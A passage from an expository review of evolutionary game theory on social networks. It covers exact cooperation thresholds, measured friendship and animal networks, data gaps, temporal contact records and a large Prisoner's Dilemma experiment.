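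Fu and colleagues attribute the survival of cooperation to a combination of features, including unequal degrees, short paths and tight groups of people with few ties. They also suggest that the slight tendency of well-connected users to link to less-connected ones reduces cooperation. This tendency is almost zero in their sample, with a degree correlation of −0.0007, so it is unlikely to explain much. They did not run the game on randomised copies, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

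Fu and colleagues consider the sample representative of the full network, but its mean degree is only about 10, compared with 17.9 for the whole site. Cooperation is usually harder to sustain when people have more ties, so the full network might have had less of it.

The Xiaonei results can't test the rule that b/c must exceed the mean degree, because a game with S = 0 is not a donation game. A donation game with T = 1.9 would have S = −0.9 and a b/c of about 2.1, far below the sample's mean degree of 10. The simulations also used strong selection, and none started from a lone cooperator.

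## Exact thresholds calculated for measured human and animal networks

The rule that b/c must exceed the mean degree is only an approximation when people have unequal numbers of friends. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Benjamin Allen and colleagues showed how to calculate the critical ratio exactly for any network, including one with triangles, communities and hubs. They applied the method to seven human and animal networks.

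The thresholds are exact only under weak selection. Players follow the death-birth rule and average their payoffs over their neighbours, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c however many neighbours it has. In simulations on networks of 100 players, the calculated thresholds were still accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%.

### Why people two steps away matter

When somebody drops their strategy, their neighbours compete to replace it with their own. Any two competitors are two steps apart, because both are tied to that person. Cooperation therefore spreads only if cooperators earn more, on average, than people two steps away from them.

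To compare these payoffs, we need to know how often people at a given distance share a strategy. Under weak selection, the calculation can treat copying as if payoffs had no influence. Everybody then copies a random neighbour, who earlier copied one of their own neighbours. Tracing a strategy back through these copies therefore gives a random walk on the network. If the walks from two people meet, their strategies have the same origin and must match. The longer the walks take to meet, the more time the two people spend with different strategies.

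Let tₙ be the expected meeting time of two walks that start from the two ends of an n-step random walk. A cooperator's strategy differs from that of somebody two steps away for a time t₂, so the cooperator pays c for that much longer. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away, and the competitor's neighbours are three steps away. The cooperator therefore receives b for longer than the competitor does, by t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) is greater than ct₂, which makes the critical ratio

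(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ equals t₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the ratio is negative, and selection can favour spite, where players harm others at a cost to themselves.

### A path of four people

Suppose four people stand in a line, numbered 1 to 4, and each is tied only to the people next to them. At every step, one of two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. Let x be the expected meeting time for walkers that start two places apart, such as at 1 and 3.

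- **End pair (1 and 2):** The walkers meet at the next step unless the one at 2 moves to 3, which has a probability of 1/4. The meeting time is 1 + x/4.
- **Middle pair (2 and 3):** They meet with probability 1/2 and otherwise end up two places apart, so the time is 1 + x/2.
- **The two ends (1 and 4):** Any move leaves them two places apart, so the time is 1 + x.
- **Two places apart (1 and 3):** The next step produces a middle pair with probability 1/2, an end pair with probability 1/4 and the two ends with probability 1/4.

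The last case gives

x = 1 + ½(1 + x/2) + ¼(1 + x/4) + ¼(1 + x) = 2 + 9x/16,

so x = 32/7. The other times are 15/7 for an end pair, 23/7 for the middle pair and 39/7 for the two ends.

The next step is to average these times over random walks of one, two and three steps, each starting from a person chosen with probability proportional to their number of ties.

| Steps | Where the walk's two ends are | Expected meeting time |
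|---|---|---|
| 1 | End pair (2/3), middle pair (1/3) | t₁ = 53/21 |
| 2 | Same person (2/3), two places apart (1/3) | t₂ = 32/21 |
| 3 | End pair (1/2), middle pair (5/12), the two ends (1/12) | t₃ = 61/21 |

The difference t₃ − t₁ is 8/21, so the critical ratio is 32/8, or 4, although the mean degree is only 1.5. In such a small group, much of a cooperator's help soon benefits its own competitors.

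The same calculation for the six-person network from the first section gives a threshold of 8.9, compared with a mean degree of 2.3. Weak selection therefore disfavours cooperation at b/c = 4, where copying the neighbour with the highest payoff left two-thirds of the players cooperating. If players sum their payoffs instead of averaging them, the threshold is 8.25.

Rewiring that network as before, so that everyone keeps the same number of ties but both triangles disappear, lowers the threshold from 8.9 to 8.2. The arrangement of ties alone can therefore change the threshold, and in this case triangles make cooperation slightly harder.

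### Size, density and unequal degrees

Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 players, generated by ten models. Selection can favour cooperation on 71% of the graphs, and every positive threshold exceeds the graph's mean degree. Konno's approximation of the threshold, the mean degree of neighbours, is reasonable for many of the graphs, but graphs with the same mean neighbour degree can have quite different thresholds.

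The 71% depends on which models and settings the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of the share of real networks that can favour cooperation. The share also depends on network size. Only one of the six possible connected networks of four people has a positive threshold, compared with 400 of the 853 for seven people.

When all N people have exactly k ties, the threshold is

(N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

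This is close to k in a large population but rises quickly as k approaches half of N. Beyond that point, selection cannot favour cooperation at all. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, derive an approximation that also covers unequal degrees. If all ties count equally, it simplifies to

(N − 2η)/(N/k̄ − 2η),

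where k̄ is the mean degree and η is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree. Equal degrees give η = 1, and more unequal degrees give a higher value. For the path of four the formula gives the exact answer, 4, and for the six-person network it gives 8.0 instead of 8.9.

In this formula, the effect of unequal degrees depends on η/N, so it shrinks in large populations unless a few hubs hold a large share of the ties. The effect does not shrink this way in Konno's threshold. One likely reason is that a cooperating hub pays c for every tie in Konno's version of the game, but only once when payoffs are averaged.

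Network size strongly affects the threshold in small, dense animal groups. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of several measured networks. The last column below shows the threshold each would have under the equal-degree formula.

| Network | Individuals | Mean degree | Threshold if degrees were equal |
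|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, frequent companions | 62 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Karate club | 34 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Japanese macaques, grooming | 24 | 8.6 | 28 |
| Forked fungus beetles, proximity | 30 | 12.3 | 65 |

The networks' actual thresholds are probably higher than these benchmarks because their degrees are unequal. Wang, Yi and colleagues' approximation gives 7.35 for the karate club, for example. The beetles have fewer than three times as many ties each as the karate club's members, but their benchmark is eleven times as high because a typical beetle is tied to more than 40% of the others.

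### Three large human networks

Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for three human networks of 4,000 to 5,300 people. The largest comes from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study in Massachusetts, and records family members, friends and co-workers as of 1971. Another combines Facebook "ego networks", each consisting of one user's friends and the ties among them. The third links physicists who wrote papers together on general relativity and quantum cosmology.

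| Network | People | Mean degree | Critical b/c | Highest T if S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 1.29 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 1.04 |
| Co-authors | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 1.36 |

The thresholds exceed the networks' mean degrees by 22%, 11% and 2%, so the simple rule is a reasonable first estimate for all three. The Framingham and co-author networks have the same mean degree and similar populations, but the Framingham threshold is about a fifth higher. The approximation based on degrees would put both thresholds near 6.5 unless degrees at Framingham were implausibly unequal, so most of the difference must come from who is tied to whom.

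The co-author figure may be less reliable. Calculating it took 23 hours, compared with 25 minutes for the Facebook network, which is about the same size. Allen and colleagues think the equations for the co-author network were badly conditioned, which means small numerical errors can grow into large ones.

The last column of the table converts each threshold into the notation used in most simulations. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

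T − S < ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1).

At S = 0, the Framingham network therefore favours cooperation only for T below about 1.29, and the Facebook network only for T below about 1.04. These ranges are much narrower than in the scale-free simulations, where cooperators often dominated up to T = 2. Under weak selection, favouring cooperation all the way up to T = 2 would require a critical ratio of 3 or less, and the simulated graphs have a mean degree of at least 4.

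The Facebook network in the table has the same mean degree as the Caltech network, but more than five times as many people. For Caltech's 762 connected users, the approximation gives a threshold of about 56, with η = 2 for a roughly exponential distribution of friend counts. This is between the two candidates from the previous section, 44 and 87. This estimate assumes averaged payoffs, which Cameron and Cintrón-Arias did not use, and the exact value could well be higher, as it is for the Framingham network.

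The Caltech network is small enough for the exact calculation, so nobody would need to rely on that estimate. The calculation requires a meeting time for every pair of people, which means almost 14 million equations for Framingham. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues put the largest population solved so far at about 5,000 and say a laptop lacks the memory for a population of about 1,000. The laptop limit depends on the software, since Allen and colleagues used an approximate solver to solve networks of 2,000 people in two to five minutes on a 2011 laptop.

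An exact calculation for the PGP network, which has 57 million pairs of users, would be larger than any published. The dating site and Xiaonei are much larger networks. For all three, researchers have to rely on simulations or approximations such as the one by Wang, Yi and colleagues.

### Schools, a karate club and their communities

Communities within a network may be worse for cooperation than the network as a whole. In the six-person network, for example, each trio on its own has a threshold of −2, so selection can never favour cooperation there, but the single tie between Ana and Dee brings the threshold for all six to 8.9.

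Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, looked for the same effect in the karate club and in friendships among fourth-graders, fifth-graders and high-school students. They split each network into two communities, or three where that made sense, and calculated thresholds for the whole network and for each community. In every case, the whole network did markedly better than each of its communities. They left out a class of third-graders because most of the children were friends with one another and the class had no clear communities.

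As a rough calculation, suppose the karate club splits into a group of 16 around the instructor and a group of 18 around the administrator. Wang, Yi and colleagues' approximation gives thresholds of about 17 and 14 for the two groups, compared with 7.6 for all 34 members. (They report 7.35 for the club because their version of the data has one fewer tie.) The approximation is less accurate for such small groups, but the gap is large.

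Much of this gap comes from group size. Splitting the club halves the population but removes only ten of its 78 ties, so people keep nearly as many friends in a much smaller group. A cooperator's help is then more likely to reach its competitors. The comparison shows that small, dense groups are bad for cooperation when isolated, but not that dividing a population of fixed size into communities would help.

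Fotouhi and colleagues tested that separately with 100,000 artificial networks of 100 people. Networks with more pronounced communities had lower thresholds on average, and so did networks with more communities at a given modularity. But the number of ties also varied, and sparse networks tend to have both higher modularity and lower thresholds. A comparison at the same mean degree would be more convincing.

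How communities are joined also makes a large difference. Fotouhi and colleagues derived approximate thresholds for groups of n people who all know one another:

| Connection | Threshold for large n | At n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one direct tie | n² | 400 |
| Two groups, one go-between | 0.4n² | 160 |
| Two groups, a chain of two go-betweens | 4n | 80 |
| Four groups in a ring | 2n | 40 |

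The exact threshold for the ring of four groups of 20 is 35.9, still almost twice the number of ties per person. Joining dense groups therefore makes cooperation possible but not easy.

In networks with two to four communities of 100 people each, Fotouhi and colleagues found that a few ties between dense communities gave lower thresholds for cooperation than many ties did. But in simulations by Lozano and colleagues, many ties between communities increased cooperation. Those simulations used strong selection and a rule of copying the neighbour with the highest payoff, so the two results don't directly conflict.

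*The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) extends the analysis to games with more than two players, in which people move around but mostly stay in their home community. When communities are almost isolated, the way they are connected no longer matters. Under weak selection, cooperation can then evolve for any number and size of communities, as long as the reward of a public good is high enough relative to its cost.

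### Why hubs raise the threshold here

Hubs usually raise the calculated threshold for cooperation, whereas in most scale-free simulations they help cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues compared four types of network, each with 100 people and a mean degree of about 4, and found that the threshold rose steadily as degrees became more unequal.

A star, which has a single hub, is the extreme case. When the hub's place becomes empty, the followers compete for it. They all received the same benefit from the hub, so they differ only in that the cooperators paid a cost. When a follower's place becomes empty, the hub is the only candidate. The benefit b therefore never affects who wins, and selection cannot favour cooperation however large b is.

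Cooperating hubs do well in the scale-free simulations because their summed payoffs strongly affect copying and because, at S = 0, they lose nothing to defectors. Neither condition holds here, and a hub that drops its strategy is almost equally likely to copy any of its neighbours.

Hubs do not always raise the threshold, though. In the earlier example of two hubs with 20 followers each, the tie between the hubs reduces the threshold from infinity to 2.6. When one hub's place becomes empty, its followers compete for it with the other hub, whose payoff depends on a different set of followers, so the benefit can affect who wins.

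With more hubs, the threshold can fall below the mean degree. Fotouhi and colleagues give the example of five hubs in a ring, each with 20 followers. The mean degree is 2 and the threshold is 1.84, which simulations confirmed. So the threshold does not always exceed the mean degree, although every positive threshold did in the 1.3 million random graphs.

These networks support cooperation because each hub has its own followers and the hubs are tied to one another. Measured networks may not have this structure, as suggested by the shortage of ties between hubs on the dating site that Holme and colleagues studied.

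### Close ties count more than the number of ties

All the thresholds so far are for networks whose ties have equal weight. Allen and colleagues' method also allows ties of different weights, where a heavier tie means that two people play more often and are more likely to copy each other. If one partner accounts for much of a person's contact, having many acquaintances does little harm to cooperation.

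Suppose everybody in a very large population has 43 ties of weight 1 and one tie of weight w. The threshold is

(w + 43)²/(w² + 43).

If w = 1, this is 44, the usual result for people with 44 equal ties. If w = 10, it falls to about 20. If w = 43, so that half of each person's contact is with a single partner, it falls to 3.9. This supports Ohtsuki and colleagues' suggestion that people with many connections may have a small effective number of neighbours.

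Close partnerships can make cooperation possible even when everybody is tied to everybody. For this to happen in a population of 100 where each person has one special partner, the tie to that partner must have more than 12 times the weight of any other tie. At 100 times the weight, the threshold is about 4.1.

Allen and colleagues found that weighting the connections changes the outcome for two animal populations, Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. Researchers had recorded which animals they saw in the same group. If every observed association counts equally, both networks are so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. Allen and colleagues then gave a weight of 1 to pairs seen together more often than chance would predict, and a very small weight to all other observed pairs. Selection can favour cooperation on these weighted networks.

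Both versions use the same animals and observations, so the result depends on what researchers count as a tie. The weighted version seems more realistic, since two zebras seen together once probably don't influence each other as much as regular companions do. But giving occasional contacts a very small weight is also an assumption, and it makes the network look as favourable as these data allow.

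The paper's other two animal networks differ in the same respect. The rhesus macaque network weights each tie by how often the two animals groomed each other, while the bottlenose dolphin network only records which animals were often together. Allen and colleagues caution that the thresholds depend on what the ties mean and should be interpreted for a specific behaviour. For example, a threshold for grooming would not necessarily apply to sharing food.

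Weights can also offset the disadvantage of hubs. Wang, Yi and colleagues divided the weight of each tie by the product of the two people's degrees, which made ties between hubs weaker than ties between people with few friends. On the path of four, this weighting makes each end tie twice as strong as the middle one and lowers the threshold from 4 to 2.25.

The same change roughly halved the karate club's threshold, from 7.35 to 3.68. Among nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 people, it raised the share that can favour cooperation from 79% to 87%. It also lowered the threshold on all 13 measured networks tested, including email, Facebook, contact and collaboration networks. With these weights, networks with more unequal degrees did better than regular ones, the reverse of the result for equal ties.

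These figures come from the approximation, not the exact method. More importantly, Wang, Yi and colleagues chose the weights because their formula suggested these would help cooperation, not by measuring how strong the ties were. It seems plausible that somebody with hundreds of contacts has a weaker tie to each one, but checking whether real ties weaken in this particular way would require data on how often people interact.

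### When the game or the comparison changes

Two 2026 studies use the same mathematics to examine how rule changes affect these thresholds. Zhang and colleagues let the benefit of cooperation depend on what a pair did in the previous round. If both cooperated, they next play a donation game with a higher benefit, b₁. Otherwise they play one with a lower benefit, b₂.

On a Barabási–Albert graph, an unchanging game with c = 1 favours cooperation only if the benefit is at least 9.92. If the game changes between benefits b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is one unit higher, a b₁ of 6.84 is enough. Benefits of 7 and 6 therefore favour cooperation together, although neither would on its own. The threshold also fell on all five measured networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. In the snowdrift game, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate, the same kind of change made cooperation harder.

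The improvement comes largely from making the dilemma milder. With benefits of 7 and 6 and a cost of 1, two players who keep cooperating earn 6 each. Someone who keeps defecting against a cooperator also earns 6, so exploiting a cooperator no longer pays more than cooperating. The only reason left to defect is to avoid losing out to another defector.

One of the five networks also appears to be mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 32 women from a town in the American South in the 1930s, with 89 ties. The well-known data set of that name records 89 attendances by 18 women at 14 social events. So 14 of the 32 "women" seem to be events, which cannot play a game. This doesn't affect the other four networks.

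*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* bases a player's fitness, and so its chance of being copied, on its own payoff plus λ times its neighbours' average payoff. A moderately positive λ lowers the threshold because the benefits a cooperator gives its neighbours also raise its own fitness. A slightly negative λ, which the paper compares to envy, raises the threshold.

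A single player with a non-zero λ can shift the threshold for the whole population. On Barabási–Albert graphs, the shift is roughly proportional to that player's number of ties, so a hub shifts the threshold far more than a player with few ties. One player still has much less effect than a whole population with the same λ, and the examples use values as large as 5 and −5. At λ = 5, a player's fitness depends five times as much on its neighbours' average payoff as on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people copy those who are successful.

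## What friendship data leave out: missing ties and the timing of contacts

The thresholds in the previous section are exact for the ties that researchers recorded, but those may not be the ties that affect cooperation. For the zebras, counting associations differently was enough to make cooperation possible. Researchers studying people make similar choices about who counts as a friend, how many friends each person may name, and how many days of contact to combine into one network.

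### Five names out of twelve

Suppose everybody in a large population exchanges help with 12 partners, but a survey lets each person name only five. The rule that b/c must exceed k then gives a threshold of 5 instead of 12. If the benefit is eight times the cost, applying the rule to the survey data would suggest that selection favours cooperation when it opposes it.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers turn names into ties. If people pick their five names at random, at least one partner names the other in 66% of pairs, and both do in 17%. Counting a tie when either person reports it gives a mean degree of 7.9, and requiring both reports gives 2.1.

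In practice, people probably name the partners they are closest to, which makes the cap less harmful. If each person's five closest partners get ten times as much contact as the other seven, the reasoning for weighted ties in the previous section puts the true threshold at 6.4, not far above 5. (This assumes that closeness is mutual.)

Add Health, a long-running study of American adolescents, is the standard example of a survey that caps the number of friends people can name. In the 1994–95 school year, about 90,000 students at 144 schools could each name up to five male and five female friends from their own school. *Identification of Heterogeneous Peer Effects* (2024) uses data on about 75,000 of these students, who have 3.47 friends on average, and 22% of them have none. *Censoring Outdegree Compromises Inferences of Social Network Peer Effects and Autocorrelation* (2010) reports that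 only about 10% of students named the maximum of ten friends. Young adolescents who can choose freely from a list name 5.5 friends on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *A short‐term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks*.

The cap therefore probably affects Add Health's mean degree only modestly. Ties lost for other reasons, such as a missing identifier for a friend, may matter more. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (2025) finds that missing ties in Add Health lead researchers to underestimate how much students influence their friends, while the cap makes little difference to the estimates for academic achievement. A cooperation threshold could be more sensitive to both the cap and other missing ties, since it depends directly on the number of ties.

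### How gaps distort degree and clustering

Kossinets (2008), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, measured these distortions by treating a large coauthorship network as complete and deleting parts of it. The network links 16,726 physicists and has a mean degree of 5.7 and a pooled clustering coefficient of 0.36.

| What is missing | Mean degree | Clustering | Share that can be missing before mean degree is off by 10% |
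|---|---|---|---|
| People | Falls | Hardly changes | 10% |
| Papers | Falls | Rises | 14% |
| Some people's survey answers | Falls | Falls | 30% |

Missing answers distort the recorded network less than missing people do, because others can still name those who didn't reply. A paper missing from coauthorship data is like a social setting, such as a sports team or a workplace, missing from a survey. A school survey leaves out many such settings, so the recorded network can look both sparser and more clustered than the real one. In most of the simulations in earlier sections, both errors would make cooperation look easier.

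Caps cause the largest errors when degrees are very unequal. A cap of eight or nine names keeps the physicists' mean degree within 10% of the true value if one person's report is enough to record a tie, but the cap has to be about 31 if both people must report it. Measuring the degree correlation to the same accuracy takes a cap of about 34 under either rule. A survey with a low cap is therefore a poor source for testing predictions about hubs or ties between them.

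Friendship data can also leave out ties to people outside the sample. In *The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior*, 155 ninth-graders each named up to five closest friends. An average of 1.12 friends per student were not in the ninth grade, so they were missing from the network.

Even an exact calculation can't correct for missing ties. Suppose 1,000 people have 12 ties each, which gives a threshold of 12.3 by the equal-degree formula in the previous section. If a survey reaches a random half of them, the data contain 500 people with about six ties each, and the calculated threshold drops to 6.1.

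### One-sided friendships

In Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues' *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), 84 students on one course rated how close they were to every other student and predicted the ratings they would get back. They expected 94% of their friendships to be mutual, but only 53% were. In five other surveys, the share of friendships that were mutual ranged from 34% to 53%.

Researchers have to decide whether to count friendships that only one person reported. Among the 84 students, the mean degree is about 13.5 if these are counted and 4.9 if only mutual friendships are.

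*Friendship networks and social status* (2012) finds that many unreturned nominations in Add Health go to students of higher social rank, so these one-sided ties are not just random mistakes. Dropping them would disproportionately remove ties to popular students.

The direction of a tie could also affect who copies whom. Almaatouq and colleagues analysed an exercise programme in which 76 participants had assigned "buddies". Participants became more active when a buddy considered them a friend, even if they didn't consider the buddy one. When only the participant considered the buddy a friend, there was no significant effect. A model in which people copy the friends they name could therefore get the direction of some influence wrong. But the result may be specific to this programme, because some participants earned money when their buddies exercised more.

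### One school, four measurements

In *Contact Patterns in a High School*, Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat (2015) compared several ways of measuring contacts and friendships among the same students. For a week in December 2013, 327 students at a school in Marseilles wore sensors that detected when two of them were face to face within about 1.5 metres. Some also kept a contact diary for one day, listed their friends or shared their Facebook connections. The last column of the table gives the result of the equal-degree formula for each network.

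| Measurement | Students | Mean degree | Threshold if degrees were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, whole week | 327 | 35.6 | 45 |
| Sensors, one day | 295 | 14.7 | 16 |
| Diaries, same day | 120 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Friendship survey | 135 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

The threshold estimates differ by a factor of seven. Part of the gap comes from low response to the diaries and the survey, but among the 109 students with both sensor and diary data for that day, the mean degree was still 9 by sensor and 5 by diary. The true thresholds are probably higher than all these estimates, because 92% of contacts were within a class and the formula does not account for such groups.

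The extra ties in the sensor data are mostly weak. Of the pairs who met, 59% spent less than two minutes together over the whole week. The longest contacts were all between students who had reported a friendship, while students who were connected on Facebook but not in the friendship survey had short contacts. The average Caltech user had 44 Facebook friends and may also have spent little time with many of them.

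As with the animal networks, the right measurement depends on the behaviour. Two minutes of contact may be enough to lend somebody a pen, but probably not to share a week's revision notes.

### Games played on contact records

A network that combines a week of contacts also loses the order in which they happened. If Ana meets Ben on Monday and Ben meets Cal on Friday, Cal's strategy can't reach Ana through Ben that week, although the combined network shows a path between them.

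Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, kept the order of contacts by running games on two sets of time-stamped records. In the first, the phones of 100 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scanned for one another every five minutes for about five months. In the second, 78 people at the 2006 INFOCOM conference carried devices that scanned for one another every two minutes for four days.

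The simulated players start as cooperators or defectors with equal probability. They play with everyone near them in each record and add up their payoffs over a set interval. Each player then picks one neighbour and copies them with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. Payoffs return to zero and the next interval begins. The intervals ranged from an hour to the whole period at MIT, and from four minutes to four days at the conference.

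Longer intervals between updates led to more cooperation. In the MIT data, cooperation rose until the interval reached two months, and from then on it matched the level on a static network that combined all the records.

Cardillo and colleagues then shuffled the records into a random order, which preserves how often each pair met but breaks up long meetings. Cooperation reached roughly the static level with intervals of a week at MIT and two hours at the conference. In a further control, active people met randomly chosen partners, and intervals of a day at MIT and half an hour at the conference were enough. The real timing of contacts therefore made cooperation harder.

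Their explanation is that, over a short interval, people are split into small groups that barely change. Consider a cooperator and a defector who spend an hour alone together at MIT, with T = 0.9 and S = 0.2. Each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, so this isn't even a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the defector earns 0.9 in each of 12 records and the cooperator earns 0.2, so the defector finishes 8.4 ahead and the cooperator is almost certain to copy the defector. With longer intervals or shuffled records, both would also meet other people, and cooperators could benefit from one another.

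A longer interval changes the network, but it also strengthens selection, because players who add up more games before comparing payoffs respond to larger differences. This is less of a concern because Cardillo and colleagues found similar results when they varied the sensitivity of the copying rule. Comparing the original records with shuffled ones avoids the problem altogether, because both can use the same interval.

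It is also unclear how much of the result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. The overall measure of cooperation covers games with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is only a quarter of that range. By the end of the conference, 91% of possible pairs had met. A network that dense should give cooperators little protection, so the extra cooperation at long intervals probably comes mostly from the other games.

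### Why a later study found the opposite

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, concluded nearly the opposite, that cooperation is usually higher when contacts change over time than on a static network. They used sensor records from a conference, an office and two years at the Marseilles school, including the week that Mastrandrea and colleagues studied. The groups ranged from 92 to 327 people, according to an earlier version of the paper (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016).

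They divided each set of records into windows of one to 24 hours. Two people are tied in a window's network if they met at least once during that window. Players play and imitate for g rounds on each network before moving to the next. The game has S = 0, payoffs are summed, and imitation is proportional.

The number of rounds played in each window, g, largely explains the disagreement. Cooperation was higher on the changing network than on the static one over a broad range of g and at almost all values of T, but lower when g was small. Li and colleagues point out that Cardillo and colleagues had players play only once on each network and update comparatively rarely. With many rounds, cooperators have time to form groups and profit from them before the ties change.

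| | Cardillo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Playing and copying | Many records, then one update | Many rounds of both on each network |
| A pair that meets often | Plays more often | Has one ordinary tie |
| Main game | Four kinds, with S from −1 to 1 | S = 0, T above 1 |
| Changing contacts, compared with a static network | Less cooperation when updates are frequent | More cooperation unless g is small |

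Neither study measured how often real people reconsider their behaviour. The conference in Li and colleagues' data lasted about 59 hours. If we took these times literally, one-hour windows with g = 100 would have everybody updating every 36 seconds, and the million rounds before measurement would replay the conference about 170 times. An update every two months, as in the longer MIT runs, seems equally odd for small favours between colleagues. Li and colleagues' setup makes more sense as a model of habits that change faster than friendships do, with each window standing for a longer period.

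For the school in 2013, the static network gives each student about 35 partners at once and counts a 20-second meeting as a full tie. Any single window has fewer ties, and cooperation is usually easier on sparse networks. Li and colleagues conclude that changing ties are enough on their own to improve cooperation, but some of the benefit may come from having fewer partners at a time. Testing a static network as sparse as a typical window would help to separate the two effects.

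The studies agree that the real timing of contacts makes cooperation harder. People tend to be active in bursts, with quiet periods between them, and cooperators find it harder to form stable groups when they are active at different times. When Li and colleagues randomised both the times and the partners, cooperation generally rose in all four data sets.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the network changes from one window to the next. They took all the ties present in either of two consecutive windows and calculated the share present in only one. Cooperation did best when this share was intermediate.

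### Whether hubs help can depend on the window

The length of the time window can reverse the effect of unequal degrees on cooperation. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) used contact records from a conference, a hospital, a school and an office. They compared each measured sequence of networks with an artificial one that had the same number of ties in every window but spread them almost evenly among people. They assumed weak selection and counted cooperation as successful if a lone cooperator's strategy took over the population.

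With windows of 30 minutes (conference and hospital) or two hours (school and office), cooperation was more likely to take over on the measured networks, where degrees are unequal, than on the artificial ones. With windows of six or 12 hours, the reverse was true. The previous section's conclusion that hubs usually raise the threshold therefore holds for the denser networks produced by longer windows but not for the sparser ones. Both results come from the same records, and only the researchers' choice of window differs.

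The order of contacts may also matter. In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025) derive a condition for cooperation that applies to any sequence of contacts. They find that cooperation benefits most when hubs take part in later interactions.

All these models assume that people learn from the same contacts they play with. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, dropped that assumption using contact records from an office, a school and a village. In their model, each person plays with everyone they met during the whole period but can copy only those they met in the current time window. This restriction lowered the critical b/c in all three places, and shorter windows lowered it further.

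The benefit remained when the times of contacts were shuffled, so it did not depend on their real timing. It came from unequal access to information. On a grid where everybody had eight partners, the threshold was 20.44. It stayed there when everybody could learn from only four or six of those partners, but fell when some people could learn from more partners than others. So hubs in the network of who learns from whom can help cooperation even where hubs in a single network for both playing and learning hurt it, and a list of friends doesn't distinguish these two kinds of hub.

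Pairwise ties can also hide groups. *When groups attract* (2026) uses 24 data sets, including school, hospital and village contacts, in which one interaction can involve many people. For email, it treats the sender and all the recipients of a message as one group. In an ordinary network, a message to ten people would become ten ties, or 55 if the recipients were also linked to each other, and each tie would be a separate game.

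### Benefits, costs and copying

Even a complete record of contacts would not contain the benefit b or the cost c of cooperating. A sensor can detect that two people stood together for ten minutes, but not whether one helped the other, what the help was worth or what it cost. Cardillo and colleagues acknowledge that their data were not collected to study cooperation.

The benefit b and the cost c both depend on the favour, so a single value of b/c can't describe a whole friendship. Telling a friend about a job opening might take a minute and be worth hundreds of times that effort. Driving the same friend to the airport might be worth only twice the driver's effort. The calculated b/c threshold for the Framingham network is 7.96, so selection would favour the first kind of help and oppose the second among the same people with the same ties.

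The units of b and c are a further difficulty. In the model, both are changes in how likely others are to copy somebody. Money or time can stand in for them only if people imitate those who have more of it, so asking people what a favour was worth to them may not reveal b.

Contact records don't contain the copying rule either. Zhao and colleagues note that weak selection disfavours cooperation at every b/c if people compare themselves with one randomly chosen neighbour, rather than with several, as in death-birth updating. When selection is strong, cooperators often survive under similar rules. So a researcher with a perfect map of the Framingham friendships and an exact value for b/c would still need to observe how people change their behaviour.

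## Experiments that place people on a chosen network

Experimenters can observe how people change their behaviour by placing them on a network and paying them to play the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters choose the network, so the ties are as artificial as in most simulations, but nobody tells the players whom to copy. Each participant sits at a computer, sees the latest moves of a few anonymous neighbours, and makes one move per round against all of them.

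### 1,229 students on two networks

The largest of these experiments took place on 20 December 2011 in 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) compared 625 students on a 25-by-25 lattice, where everybody had four neighbours, with 604 students on a network with hubs. Students on the second network had between 2 and 16 neighbours, and the share with k neighbours fell as k^−2.7. A computer program assigned positions at random, so classmates were rarely neighbours.

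Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. In the normalized notation, T is 1.43 and S is 0. Simulations of scale-free networks predict high levels of cooperation at these payoffs.

The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbours, without knowing when the game would end. They had 20 seconds for each move. If they ran out of time, a computer moved for them, usually by repeating their last move. The computer made about 10% of all moves. The students then played 59 more rounds, and everybody's neighbours changed every round.

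Cooperation began at about 60% on both networks, fell quickly to about 40%, and then declined slowly to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical. The variation in how often individual students cooperated was also statistically indistinguishable between the two networks. On the network with hubs, cooperation showed no clear trend with the number of neighbours, although there were too few hubs for a precise estimate.

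When neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. But the same students had just watched cooperation decline for 51 rounds, so this part of the experiment is a weak test of whether fixed neighbours help. The comparison between the two networks is much stronger evidence.

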